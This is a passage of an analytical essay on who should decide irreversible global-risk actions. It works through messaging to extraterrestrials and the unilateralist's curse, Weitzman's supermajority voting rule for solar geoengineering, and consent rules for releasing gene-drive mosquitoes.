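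Supporters also argue that if every civilisation only listens, none will hear anything. Zaitsev wrote in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that the purpose of sending messages was to end the "Great Silence" by telling others that they are not alone. Some supporters hope to receive scientific knowledge or solutions to human problems in return.

Opponents point out that many societies on Earth collapsed after meeting more technologically advanced ones. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning. Human history is a poor guide to other species, but no worse than the hope that advanced civilisations must have outgrown aggression. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022) describes some opponents who ask only for careful wording and others who want a moratorium until the whole world agrees.

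Haqq-Misra preferred to let people listen for extraterrestrials and send them messages freely until either effort succeeds, and then to suspend all messages for a global discussion. His policy treats the expected effect of contact as zero because nobody knows whether it is positive or negative. That uncertainty does not justify assuming zero, especially if contact might end civilisation.

### Rules that leave out the consultation

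The oldest rule covers only replies to a signal. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989) states that nobody should reply until "appropriate international consultations" have taken place. The academy, an association of space experts, left the procedure for those consultations to a later agreement.

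Its SETI committee came closest to supplying one in the *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995), which also covered first messages. Under it, a United Nations committee and other organisations would try to reach a consensus on whether to send a message and what it should say. The General Assembly would then consider making the decision. States would send nothing before the consultations and would refuse to help anyone who broke the rules. The draft didn't specify how large a majority the Assembly would need, or what would happen if the consultations produced no consensus.

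The academy presented both texts to the United Nations in 2000. At a meeting in Valencia in 2006, however, its SETI study group deleted a clause from a new draft that called for consultation before any further deliberate transmissions, according to Centauri Dreams (2007). In *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011), Billingham and Benford asked whether such decisions should stay with individuals, small groups or national organisations, and proposed a series of international meetings on the question.

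In February 2015 a group that included Brin and the entrepreneur Elon Musk called for a "worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion" before anyone sent a message. They didn't explain who would have to take part or when it would end. Shostak objected that he didn't know "what the decision metric is". His complaint is fair, but it supports designing a metric as much as it supports going ahead without one.

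Under the academy's newest rules, the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026), researchers should not reply to a confirmed signal before consultations through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies. The declaration again leaves the procedure to a separate agreement, 37 years after such an agreement was first promised. A footnote excludes messages sent before anyone has detected a signal. The academy therefore has no rule for messages sent when people know nothing about the recipient, although it asks for restraint when they know at least something.

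Even the consultation on the declaration was small. Garrett, Denning and colleagues, who led the revision, reported in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025) that they had invited more than 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and received 30 responses, most of them favorable. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026), however, announced that the update had involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners.

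None of these rules is legally binding. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) argues that because nobody can prevent unauthorised transmissions, guidelines have to be reasonable enough for would-be senders to follow them voluntarily. That gives the people most eager to transmit a good deal of influence over the rules.

### Why the most optimistic group decides

Suppose that sending a powerful message would be harmful, and that 20 groups could each send one. Each group studies the question separately and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that sending would be good. The chance that all 20 get it right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one sends the message is about 64%. To bring the overall risk down to 5%, each group would have to cut its chance of error to roughly one in 400.

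Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, named the problem and gave the general formula. If *N* actors each have a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful act, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. They compared this with the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

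All the actors in the model want what is best for everyone, and their estimates are right on average. The harm comes from letting the highest estimate decide. In one version, the true value of an act is −1 and each estimate typically misses by about 1 in either direction. The act then goes ahead 16% of the time with one actor, 58% with five, and 97% with 20.

A real example is the release of European rabbits in Australia. Many landowners could have introduced them, but it took only one. Thomas Austin did so in 1859, thinking that a few rabbits would do little harm, and they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

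Something similar may have happened with messaging. A critic writing for the SETI League reports that the SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, rejected a proposal from Shostak and his colleague Douglas Vakoch to begin powerful transmissions to nearby stars. The refusal didn't prevent a message, because Vakoch then founded METI International, which sent the one in 2017.

### Three ways to hold back

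Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. They described three ways to apply it.

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. If the five actors in the example averaged their estimates, the chance of wrongly going ahead would fall from 58% to about 1%. Sharing isn't always possible, because the actors may not know of one another or the information may itself be dangerous. People also keep disagreeing after hearing the same facts. With extraterrestrials there are few facts to share, and Brin has described the subject as dominated by opinion.

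An actor who can't consult the others can correct her own estimate. She asks what the act is probably worth if she is the only person who favours it, much as a careful bidder at an auction offers less than she thinks an item is worth. In one of the paper's examples, with the same typical error of 1, each of two such actors should go ahead only if her estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if her estimate is above 1. These corrections require assumptions about how often such acts are good and how large people's errors are, and nobody knows either for messages to extraterrestrials.

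Under the remaining approach, people keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act. They could follow existing laws or customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would reduce the chance of wrongly approving the act to 16%, because only one judgement could go wrong. A majority vote among the five actors would reduce it to about 3%. Deferring to national law doesn't help much with a global risk, since the most optimistic country would then decide.

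These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. If all 20 groups relied on the same report and it misled them 5% of the time, the chance that somebody acted would be 5% instead of 64%, but a vote wouldn't reduce it. In a mixed case, there might be a 4% chance that a shared mistake misleads everyone, and each group might also have about a 1% chance of going wrong by itself. Someone would then act about 22% of the time, and a majority vote would still fail about 4% of the time. So a vote protects against one group's eccentric judgement much better than against a belief that the whole field holds for bad reasons.

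The result of a vote also depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues mostly considered votes among those able to carry out the act, because such people are easier to identify. They admitted that this could bias the result, since people who think an act is harmful may never build the means to do it. A vote among people with transmitters and messages ready to send would have this fault. A vote among everyone the act could affect would avoid this fault, but for messaging it would have to include the whole world.

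### The case for acting alone

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that existing institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it on for testing, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. An entrepreneur can likewise try an idea that most people think worthless, since society gains from the few that work. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare but extreme harms, for poorly regulated fields and for new technologies. Messaging fits at least the first two descriptions, and it has no later trial to catch a harmful message before it takes effect, nor can anyone recall a radio signal.

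A more hostile essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that people already face enough pressure to conform. It lists people who did great good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and his co-authors had themselves noted that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They suggested that lone action may appear to have turned out well because people remember its successes better than its failures, because humanity was lucky, or because the curse usefully offset people's tendency to obey too much. If people still obey too much, removing the curse alone could make things worse.

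Conformity can also protect a bad majority. Daniel Ellsberg, a former war planner, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak, and many had helped run the war. Bostrom and colleagues replied that a wider vote, including the American public, might have supported him. That answer works only if the person deciding whether to defer can tell which group's votes should count.

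These examples are weaker evidence about global catastrophes. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have washed their hands for nothing. No such list could include a lone act that ended civilisation, because nobody would be left to compile it. The historical record therefore supports tolerating dissenters whose mistakes others can correct. It also supports letting people argue for unpopular views, which the principle of conformity allows.

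### When one actor can block something good

The curse also works in reverse when an act needs everyone's agreement, because the most pessimistic participant then decides. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays dead. If 20 participants each had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, they would block a good proposal 64% of the time.

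Under the principle of conformity, people with a veto should therefore also use it less often than their own judgement suggests. An objector should estimate the proposal's value on the assumption that everyone else supports it. If worldwide agreement were required before anyone sent a message, as some have urged, a single government could prevent contact that would have helped everyone.

### What British adults wanted

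Hatfield and Trueblood, a physicist and a legal scholar at Oxford, used a poll to ask the public who should decide. In September 2019 the polling company Survation put two questions to about 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom. The first asked them to imagine that scientists had received an unmistakable message from a distant planet, and to choose how humanity should determine its response. The most popular choice was a team of scientists, with 39%. Only 11% chose a citizens' assembly. The rest preferred elected representatives or a planet-wide referendum, or had no clear preference.

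The second question asked how people would vote in a worldwide referendum on whether to reply. Of those surveyed, 56% would vote to make contact, 13% would vote against it, 10% would not vote and 21% didn't know. More men than women would vote for contact (65% to 47%). Women were much more likely than men to be unsure or to abstain, but no more likely to be opposed.

Hatfield and Trueblood stressed that they had polled only one country, at a time when the dispute over leaving the European Union had strained Britons' trust in both politicians and referendums. Opinion may also depend on the wording. A YouGov poll in 2015 found 46% of Britons in favour of communicating with extraterrestrials and 33% against. Most importantly for messaging, the 2019 survey was about answering a civilisation that had already made itself known. Someone who would answer a greeting might still oppose announcing Earth's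 position to anyone who might be listening. Respondents to the first question also had to choose a single method, although many of the people the researchers spoke to in person wanted a mixture.

Hatfield and Trueblood also proposed a mixture. Scientists would lead the decision, but broad regions of the world, rather than national governments, would nominate them. The public would contribute through polls and citizens' assemblies, and elected politicians who specialise in science, such as the heads of parliamentary science committees, would ideally take part. The scientists could judge technical questions such as how to make a message intelligible, while the wider group would help to judge whether to send one. The proposal is more definite than anything in the academy's declarations, but Hatfield and Trueblood don't specify how many participants would have to agree, or whether the public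 could overrule the scientists.

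## Solar geoengineering: how large a majority of the world should be required

People who disagree about sending messages to other stars mostly disagree about what would happen. Solar geoengineering adds a conflict of interests, because all countries share one atmosphere and a cooler planet would suit some better than others. Starting from that conflict, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out how large a majority of the world should have to agree before anyone went ahead.

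### Cooling the planet from the stratosphere

In stratospheric aerosol injection, the best-understood method, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up. The gas forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight, and blocking about 1% of it would cool the Earth noticeably. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the planet in the same way by about 0.5°C, but the effect faded after a year or two. Aircraft would therefore have to replace the droplets more often than Baum assumed.

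Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, used an estimate of about $8 billion a year for the direct cost of solar geoengineering. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* gives a higher figure, tens of billions of dollars a year, for a fleet of specialised aircraft that would take many years to develop. *Re-examining the cost of stratospheric aerosol injection* found that a large programme could cost $100 billion a year. Even $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's income, and far less than the cost of giving up fossil fuels.

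The main attraction is speed. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so ending emissions would stop further warming but hardly reverse it. In 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the world would warm by at least 1.8°C even if every country kept its promises on emissions, according to SRM360's *UNEP Avoids SRM in Report on “Inevitable” Overshoot of 1.5°C*. Injections could hold temperatures down in the meantime. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* judged that well-informed and globally coordinated use could ease many, but not all, of the effects of climate change. Most of the evidence comes from computer models.

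Injections would not remove the carbon dioxide that is making the oceans more acidic, and they could damage the ozone layer. They could also move rain from one region to another. In climate models, cooling only the northern hemisphere pushes the tropical rains south and dries out the Sahel, the belt of farmland south of the Sahara. Governments that can offset warming may also feel less pressure to cut the emissions that cause it.

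If the flights suddenly stopped, most of the warming that the droplets had masked would return within a decade or two, several times faster than the planet is warming now. A gap of a few months would matter much less, because the droplets take a year or more to clear. Another country with aircraft ready could take over in that time, unless only one country was able to run the programme or one of the disasters Baum feared had grounded every fleet.

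### The country that wants the most cooling

Cutting emissions is expensive and everyone shares the benefit, so it attracts free riders, who enjoy the benefit without paying for it. Weitzman noticed that geoengineering has the opposite problem. It is so cheap that a single country might do it alone, and nobody else could easily undo it. If each country is free to act, the one that wants the most cooling, which Weitzman called the free driver, sets the level for everybody.

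This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that nobody has to be mistaken. The free driver may understand the effects and want more cooling than its neighbours do.

Weitzman thought that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could carry out solar geoengineering "if unopposed". Joshua Horton, Wake Smith and David Keith later concluded that only the United States and China could inject particles into the stratosphere on a large scale over other countries' objections (Salata Institute, *New paper: Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*). The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) summarises another researcher's findings, which also suggest that a rogue actor is unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. These findings reduce the free-driver problem but do not remove it, because the two countries that could ignore everyone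 else are also the hardest to restrain. In *Planetary Power* (2026), Lazard warns that states and companies increasingly look to geoengineering for a strategic advantage.

### Deriving the majority

Suppose the world votes yes or no on a programme that would help some people and harm others. Each person it harms loses *a* if it goes ahead, and each person it would help loses *b* if it doesn't. Let *w*, which Weitzman writes as the Greek letter lambda, be the loss from doing too much as a share of both losses together:

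*w* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If everyone votes according to their own interests and a share *s* votes yes, permission costs the world (1 − *s*)*a* per person and refusal costs *sb*. Permission does less damage when

*sb* > (1 − *s*)*a*, which is the same as *s* > *w*.

So the proposal should pass only if the share in favour is greater than *w*. If the harm is nine times as bad as the forgone benefit, *w* is 9/10, and more than 90% must vote in favour. In a world of 100 people, 85 votes in favour would not be enough, because refusal would deprive the supporters of 85 units of benefit, while permission would do 135 units of harm to the 15 opponents. With 92 in favour, refusal would deprive supporters of 92 units, and permission would do only 72 units of harm.

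The formula is closely related to the break-even risk, which was about 17% for a benefit of 20 and a loss of 100. In a vote with the same stakes, the world should go ahead if the programme would harm fewer than 17% of people, which means requiring a majority of more than 83%.

### Voting on how much

Governments would also have to choose how strongly to cool the planet, and Weitzman proved his main result for this case. Each country has a preferred level. Every unit above it costs each of its citizens *w*, and every unit below it costs them 1 − *w*. Now imagine raising the level a little at a time. Each step hurts the share of people who already have as much cooling as they want, *F*, and helps everyone else. The total loss stops falling when

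*wF* = (1 − *w*)(1 − *F*), which gives *F* = 1 − *w*.

At the best level, then, a share 1 − *w* of the world wants no more and a share *w* would like more. Voters can reach that level without anyone calculating it if raising the level requires a share *w* of the votes and lowering it requires only 1 − *w*. When *w* is one half, this is the familiar result that majority voting selects the level the middle voter wants.

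Weitzman proposed a three-quarters majority, which treats too much geoengineering as three times as bad as too little. He called the choice somewhat arbitrary, and suggested that a more cautious person might prefer four-fifths and a less cautious one two-thirds. The table shows the combined losses of five countries with equal populations that want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5°C of cooling, counting each degree too much as 3 and each degree too little as 1.

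| How the level is set | Cooling | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may act | 0°C | 3.0 |
| Three-quarters needed to raise it | 0.2°C | 2.8 |
| Simple majority | 0.5°C | 3.7 |
| Any country may act alone | 1.5°C | 13.5 |

The three-quarters rule gives the best result, but a total ban comes close, and leaving each country free to act is far worse than either. With these numbers, stopping the free driver from acting alone matters much more than finding exactly how large a majority to require.

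Under Weitzman's proposal, a quarter of the votes would be enough to reduce the injections at any time. This low threshold could become dangerous once a programme had run for decades, because a sudden cut might then do more harm than continuing. In that case, too little geoengineering would be a worse mistake than too much, so reductions should require the higher threshold and increases the lower one. A treaty could address this by limiting how fast injections may be reduced.

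### Stakes, votes and enforcement

Weitzman's result requires everyone to have the same *w* and to lose at the same rate for every degree of error. He called this "a very strong assumption" and admitted that he couldn't give it a strong foundation. If losses differ, a vote doesn't measure how much the people who object would lose. Suppose 92 people out of 100 would each gain 1 from a programme, while the other eight are farmers who would lose the monsoon and be worse off by 20 each. The programme would pass a 90% vote even though the total loss would be 160 and the total gain only 92. Compensation could help, but Weitzman wanted to avoid payments because arguments over who pays have done so much to obstruct agreements on emissions.

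Countries have little reason to misstate how much cooling they want. A country that wants 1.5°C of cooling gains nothing by demanding 5°C, because the rule counts how many people want more, not how much more they want. But the model leaves out deals between countries. A rich country that wanted more cooling could offer loans or trade concessions to governments that didn't, and their votes would then be little evidence of how the cooling would affect their people.

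Weitzman gave each country votes in proportion to its population and assumed that all its citizens wanted the same thing. Because citizens will disagree, a proposal could pass a three-quarters vote with only minority support. If governments with 76% of the world's people vote yes, each backed by 60% of its citizens, and everyone else is opposed, the proposal passes with the support of about 46% of humanity. The threshold also determines who has a veto. India and China each have between 17% and 18% of the world's population, so they could block a proposal together under a 75% rule, and either could do so alone under a 90% rule. The United States, with about 4%, could not block a proposal alone under either rule. Giving each state one vote would change all of this, and that choice is part of the dispute over consent, discussed later.

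The United States would therefore have to accept an assembly that could easily outvote it on something it can do alone. Weitzman imagined an executive that would penalise countries for disobeying, but he had no good explanation for why they would join. Punishing a nuclear power for a violation would be much harder than detecting one, which should be easy. Physics World's *Could an anti-global-warming atmospheric spraying programme really work?* reports a finding that a large programme would be unlikely to stay secret.

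The parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they take nearly all their decisions by consensus. In November 2026 their conference in Antalya ended without adopting its main decision because the European Union, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a draft that didn't mention fossil fuels, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026).

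### When voters disagree about the facts

The derivation assumes that each voter knows whether geoengineering would be good for her, so an 80% vote in favour means that it would help 80% of people. Suppose instead that it would either help everyone or harm everyone, and people disagree about which. The votes are then evidence about which is true, and the world should go ahead if the probability that the programme is beneficial, rather than the share of votes for it, exceeds *w*.

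The test can be much easier to pass than a requirement for a majority of *w*. Suppose 100 voters decide independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, and split 55 to 45 in favour. If the programme had a 50% chance of being beneficial before the vote, the result raises that probability to about 98%. That is enough to pass even when *w* is 90%, although only 55% of voters were in favour. The test can also be harder to pass if the voters share a mistake, for instance because they all rely on the same climate models.

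Disagreements about geoengineering are partly about what people want and partly about what the technology would do. An Indian farmer and a Canadian one may want different temperatures, and both may be wrong about how the injections would affect rainfall. No single threshold suits both kinds of disagreement. Experts could assess the effects first, and the world could then vote on whether it wants them, but this works only to the extent that the experts can predict the effects.

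### If nobody knows *w*

The rule converts a ratio of harms into a majority, so uncertainty about the ratio becomes uncertainty about the majority.

| Harm of too much compared with too little | Share of votes required |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | 33% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 3 times as bad | 75% |
| 9 times as bad | 90% |
| 99 times as bad | 99% |

Informed people could defend any row. Those who fear that civilisation would not survive a sudden return of the warming will choose the bottom row, while those who fear the collapse of the ice sheets may choose the top one, which would let a third of the world impose geoengineering on the rest. Weitzman assumed that too much geoengineering was a worse error than too little, but noted that the reverse could hold in some scenarios.

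When advisers disagree about the harm, averaging the majorities they recommend can give the wrong threshold. If one adviser thinks too much geoengineering is as bad as too little, and another thinks it is 99 times as bad, the average of their two thresholds is about 75%. But if each adviser is equally likely to be right, the expected harm from too much is 50 times the expected harm from too little, and the correct threshold is 98%. The higher estimate largely determines the result, as it did in Clancy's calculations about science, and under deep uncertainty nobody can say how much weight it deserves.

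Voters might also vote yes only when they think the benefit is worth the risk. Their votes would then already reflect how bad a disaster would be, and setting a high threshold for the same reason would count that danger twice. The ballot would have to make clear whether people should say what they expect to happen or whether they would accept the risk.

Weitzman hoped that countries would choose the required majority, *w*, at a constitutional convention, before they knew who would want the technology. Buchanan and Tullock relied on the same kind of ignorance. Countries are already losing that ignorance, because hot countries can guess that they will want more cooling than cold ones will. Weitzman's argument supports requiring more than a simple majority if too much cooling is a worse mistake than too little, but it can't show that 75% is better than 90%.

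### Who has decided so far

The world has never voted on geoengineering. The closest thing to a global decision came in 2010, when the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to prevent any geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, except small, controlled studies, until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. According to ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, the parties reaffirmed the decision by consensus in 2024 and urged governments to carry it out.

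This moratorium is formally stricter than any supermajority rule, because a single objector could stop the parties from lifting it. But it is much weaker in practice, since it isn't legally binding and the United States, one of the two countries best able to ignore it, never joined the convention.

Attempts to go further have failed at the UN Environment Assembly, which also seeks consensus. In 2019 Switzerland proposed an assessment of geoengineering, and the United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition. In 2024 Switzerland proposed a group of experts to examine the subject. Opponents saw this as a veiled attempt to legitimize the technology, and a rival push for an outright ban also failed, according to the news report *Solar geoengineering international rules stalemate*. Governments that wanted more information and governments that wanted a ban blocked each other, leaving the 2010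 decision as the only international restraint. In May 2026 a UNEP working paper concluded that solar geoengineering was not a viable response to climate change but favoured further research under global oversight.

Much smaller groups have stopped particular projects. Harvard researchers planned an experiment called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release up to two kilograms of mineral dust in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. The first flight, planned for 2021 in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing anything. The Sámi Council, which represents organisations of the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted the Sámi and that the technology itself was too dangerous. The project's advisory committee recommended a delay, the flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

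The test flight would have posed almost no physical danger to anyone in Sweden. The Sámi were objecting to where the research might lead, which concerns everyone, and they succeeded although they make up only about one in 100,000 of the world's people. In Weitzman's assembly, their votes would have almost no effect on the outcome. That counts against the assembly if a small people with a distinct way of life deserves more than its share of the votes, and against SCoPEx's critics if it doesn't.

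Mexico's government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, after an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons of sulphur dioxide there without permission. The government cited the 2010 moratorium, which therefore had some influence despite lacking legal force. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida's law allows up to five years in prison. Some supporters of the state bans believe, without good evidence, that aircraft already secretly spray the public with chemicals. None of these bans could protect residents from a programme elsewhere, since particles released over another country would also cool Florida.

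Other governments have paid for research without asking the rest of the world. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £56.8 million programme that covers science and governance. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) acknowledges that there is still no agreement on who will decide whether to use the technology. In two studies that ARIA funded, politics, strategic rivalry and national sovereignty tended to drive negotiations more than concern about the climate, and participants often overlooked the scientific experts. If real negotiations went the same way, countries in a world assembly would vote according to their alliances as much as their exposure to heat or drought.

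Private companies need even less agreement. Stardust, a US-Israeli company, has raised about $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell its system to governments. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (2026) reports that Stardust published its own voluntary code of conduct that month, and that researchers criticised the company for not disclosing what its particles were made of. In October, more than 250 researchers, advocates and funders met privately in Reykjavik and remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

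### Whether to ban it before anyone can use it

Since 2022 a group of academics has campaigned for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. Governments that joined would not fund its development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on the technology or use it. They would also oppose treating it as a policy option in international bodies. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* reports that more than 600 academics support the proposal.

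In work that the University of Amsterdam describes, the legal scholar Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and her colleagues argued again in November 2026 that precaution in international law ordinarily restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. They argue that only full-scale deployment of solar geoengineering could supply that evidence, and people would already be living with the consequences, so further research can't make it safe to approve deployment. They add that inviting people to help oversee research doesn't give them the power to stop it, so Harvard and ARIA could consult every country and still make the decision themselves.

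Small experiments can test only some of the risks of solar geoengineering. SCoPEx, a cancelled balloon experiment, could have shown how particles behave in the stratosphere but not what years of injections would do to the monsoon. Still, research can reveal a danger even when it can't prove safety. If a small experiment showed that a particle destroyed ozone quickly, governments could rule it out before anyone used it in an emergency. Scientists also learned a good deal about the effects on climate from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, although a single eruption is a poor guide to decades of injections.

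Critics of the agreement say that a ban on research would block this learning and leave a future government to choose in a crisis with little evidence. Wewerinke-Singh and her colleagues reply that atmospheric and climate research would remain unrestricted. This answers part of the objection, because scientists could still run models and study volcanoes. But they couldn't test equipment or particles outdoors, and such tests might provide some of the most useful warnings. One argument for a ban is that research can build up companies and institutions that stand to gain from a favourable answer, as Stardust's investors already do.

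The critics also say that a ban would silence countries that might benefit from geoengineering. Michael Thompson, who runs a group that promotes public deliberation on the subject, complained when UNEP left it out of its 2026 report on passing 1.5°C. He wrote that silence also affects "how an option develops and who gets to shape it" (SRM360). The campaigners deny that advocating restrictions silences anyone. Their advocacy does not, but an agreement to keep geoengineering out of international bodies would make it harder for a country that favours it to raise it there.

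Hot and poor countries take different positions on solar geoengineering. African environment ministers called in 2023 for a global mechanism to prevent its use, and Fiji led the Pacific islands in pressing for the 2024 reaffirmation of the moratorium. In May 2026 a working group set up by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, began to evaluate the technology's risks and design rules to govern it, with deadly heatwaves in mind (*Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* (2026)). If a binding ban required consensus, India could block it alone. Under Weitzman's three-quarters rule, countries with just over a quarter of the world's people could prevent any injections, but India could continue to study them.

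## Gene drives: agreement among states and consent of local communities

A gene drive is a genetic change that parents pass to nearly all of their offspring instead of the usual half, so a small release can spread it through a wild population. Scientists hope to use one against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. A release could affect a whole continent and be impossible to undo, although losing a species of mosquito would hardly endanger civilisation. Governments have already negotiated over who must agree to a release.

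### How a drive spreads

An animal inherits one set of chromosomes from each parent and normally passes a given version of a gene to half of its offspring. The usual engineered gene drive contains instructions for the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome that lacks the drive, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so almost every offspring inherits it, and the copying repeats in the next generation.

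If a share *q* of the chromosomes carries the drive, the share without it falls from 1 − *q* to (1 − *q*)² in one generation, because only mosquitoes with no drive on either chromosome pass on chromosomes without it. Starting from 1%, the drive reaches about 27% of chromosomes after five generations and 92% after eight. An ordinary gene that neither helped nor harmed its carriers would stay at about 1%. These figures assume perfect copying, random mating and no harm to the mosquito, but a drive can still spread if it does some harm.

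Some researchers want to use a drive to stop mosquitoes from carrying the malaria parasite, while others want to eliminate the mosquitoes. In 2018 Kyrou, Crisanti and colleagues reported a drive that makes females sterile if they inherit two copies. It wiped out caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main carriers of malaria in Africa, within 7 to 11 generations.

Borders wouldn't stop such a drive. Researchers in Mali have caught malaria mosquitoes flying high above the ground, where the wind could carry them up to 300 kilometres in a night. Unlike a modified crop, which farmers can stop planting, the mosquitoes couldn't be recalled after release. Scientists have proposed releasing a second drive to overwrite a faulty one, though this would leave some engineered DNA behind and couldn't restore a population that had already died out.

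### The cost of delay and the fear of harm

*Malaria deaths climb in 2025 as funding pressure looms, WHO says* (Santhosh, 2026) reports World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that malaria killed 634,000 people in 2025, about 6,000 more than in 2024, and that there were 287 million cases. The number of cases per 1,000 people at risk rose from 59 in 2015 to 64.2 in 2025.

Nobody knows how many people would die because a gene drive was delayed. Suppose a drive had a one in five chance of working and, if it worked, would prevent half of the 634,000 malaria deaths each year. Each year of delay would then lead to 0.2 × 0.5 × 634,000, or about 63,000, expected deaths. This estimate would be lower if existing methods improved. In Burkina Faso, reported malaria deaths fell by 44% in a year without any gene drive, from about 3,500 to just under 2,000, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records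 Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026).

Eight conservation and Indigenous groups set out the main ecological fears in *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), a motion they put to the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). They feared that engineered genes could spread to other species and that losing an important species could disrupt whole food webs. They also argued that testing a modified organism by itself can't predict its effects in a complex ecosystem, and that international liability rules are too weak.

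For *Anopheles gambiae*, some of these fears look less serious than others. A 2019 review by Collins and colleagues found no predator known to depend on it alone. The drive could spread to close relatives through interbreeding, but several of those species also carry malaria. It is harder to predict whether another mosquito species would take its place. Mosquitoes could also evolve resistance to the drive, and malaria might then return to people who had lost their immunity. Cage experiments and computer models can only partly answer such questions, and nobody is known to have released an engineered gene drive in the wild. Ecologists know even less about what a drive would do in pollinating insects or soil microbes.

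### What governments agreed in 2018

Before the November 2018 conference of the Convention on Biological Diversity in Egypt, campaigners wanted governments to rule out releases of gene-drive organisms. ETC Group's *Synthetic Biology, Genome Editing and Gene Drives* called for measures to prevent releases and to protect the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities. African governments largely resisted a moratorium because they wanted to keep gene drives available as a possible tool against malaria. The convention's parties decide by consensus, so neither side could get its position adopted without the other's agreement.

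States compromised in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* decision, which calls on governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider releasing gene-drive organisms, even experimentally, only after a sound case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to limit harm. "Where appropriate", governments should also have "sought or obtained" the consent or "approval and involvement" of Indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect.

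Because the wording is "sought or obtained", a government can meet the requirement by asking a village for consent, even if the village refuses. The requirement also applies only in accordance with "national circumstances and legislation", so each government can largely decide whose consent it needs. The conditions don't include the consent of neighbouring countries, and the decision isn't legally binding.

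Both sides have since found support in this text. Jim Thomas of ETC Group said it "puts the power back in the hands of local communities", according to Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction*. Seven years later, the Australian foundation Minderoo cited the same decision as a reason IUCN could not adopt a moratorium. Minderoo's reading fits the wording better, because a rule that sets conditions for considering releases implies that some may go ahead.

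At later conferences, the parties have worked on how to assess the risks. In 2022 they set up an expert group to look at new developments in synthetic biology, the broader field that includes gene drives (Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2024)). In 2024 they backed guidance on assessing gene drives, which critics called "hollowed out", according to Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*. In October 2026, in Yerevan, they adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

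### A moratorium that failed by one vote

IUCN's votes don't bind governments, but they influence conservation policy. IUCN counts the votes of its government members separately from those of non-governmental and Indigenous organisations, and a motion needs a majority in both groups (IUCN, 2025). In 2004 its members called for a moratorium on further releases of genetically modified organisms. The state members voted 84 to 48 in favour, with 12 taking no position, according to GMWatch's *The full spec on World Conservation Union's call for a GM moratorium* (2004).

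In October 2025 the members met in Abu Dhabi and voted on two motions on synthetic biology. They first adopted a policy of judging each use separately, which Truthdig reports won 88% of the vote. The next day they approved five amendments to the motion for a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species, then narrowly rejected the amended motion, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025).

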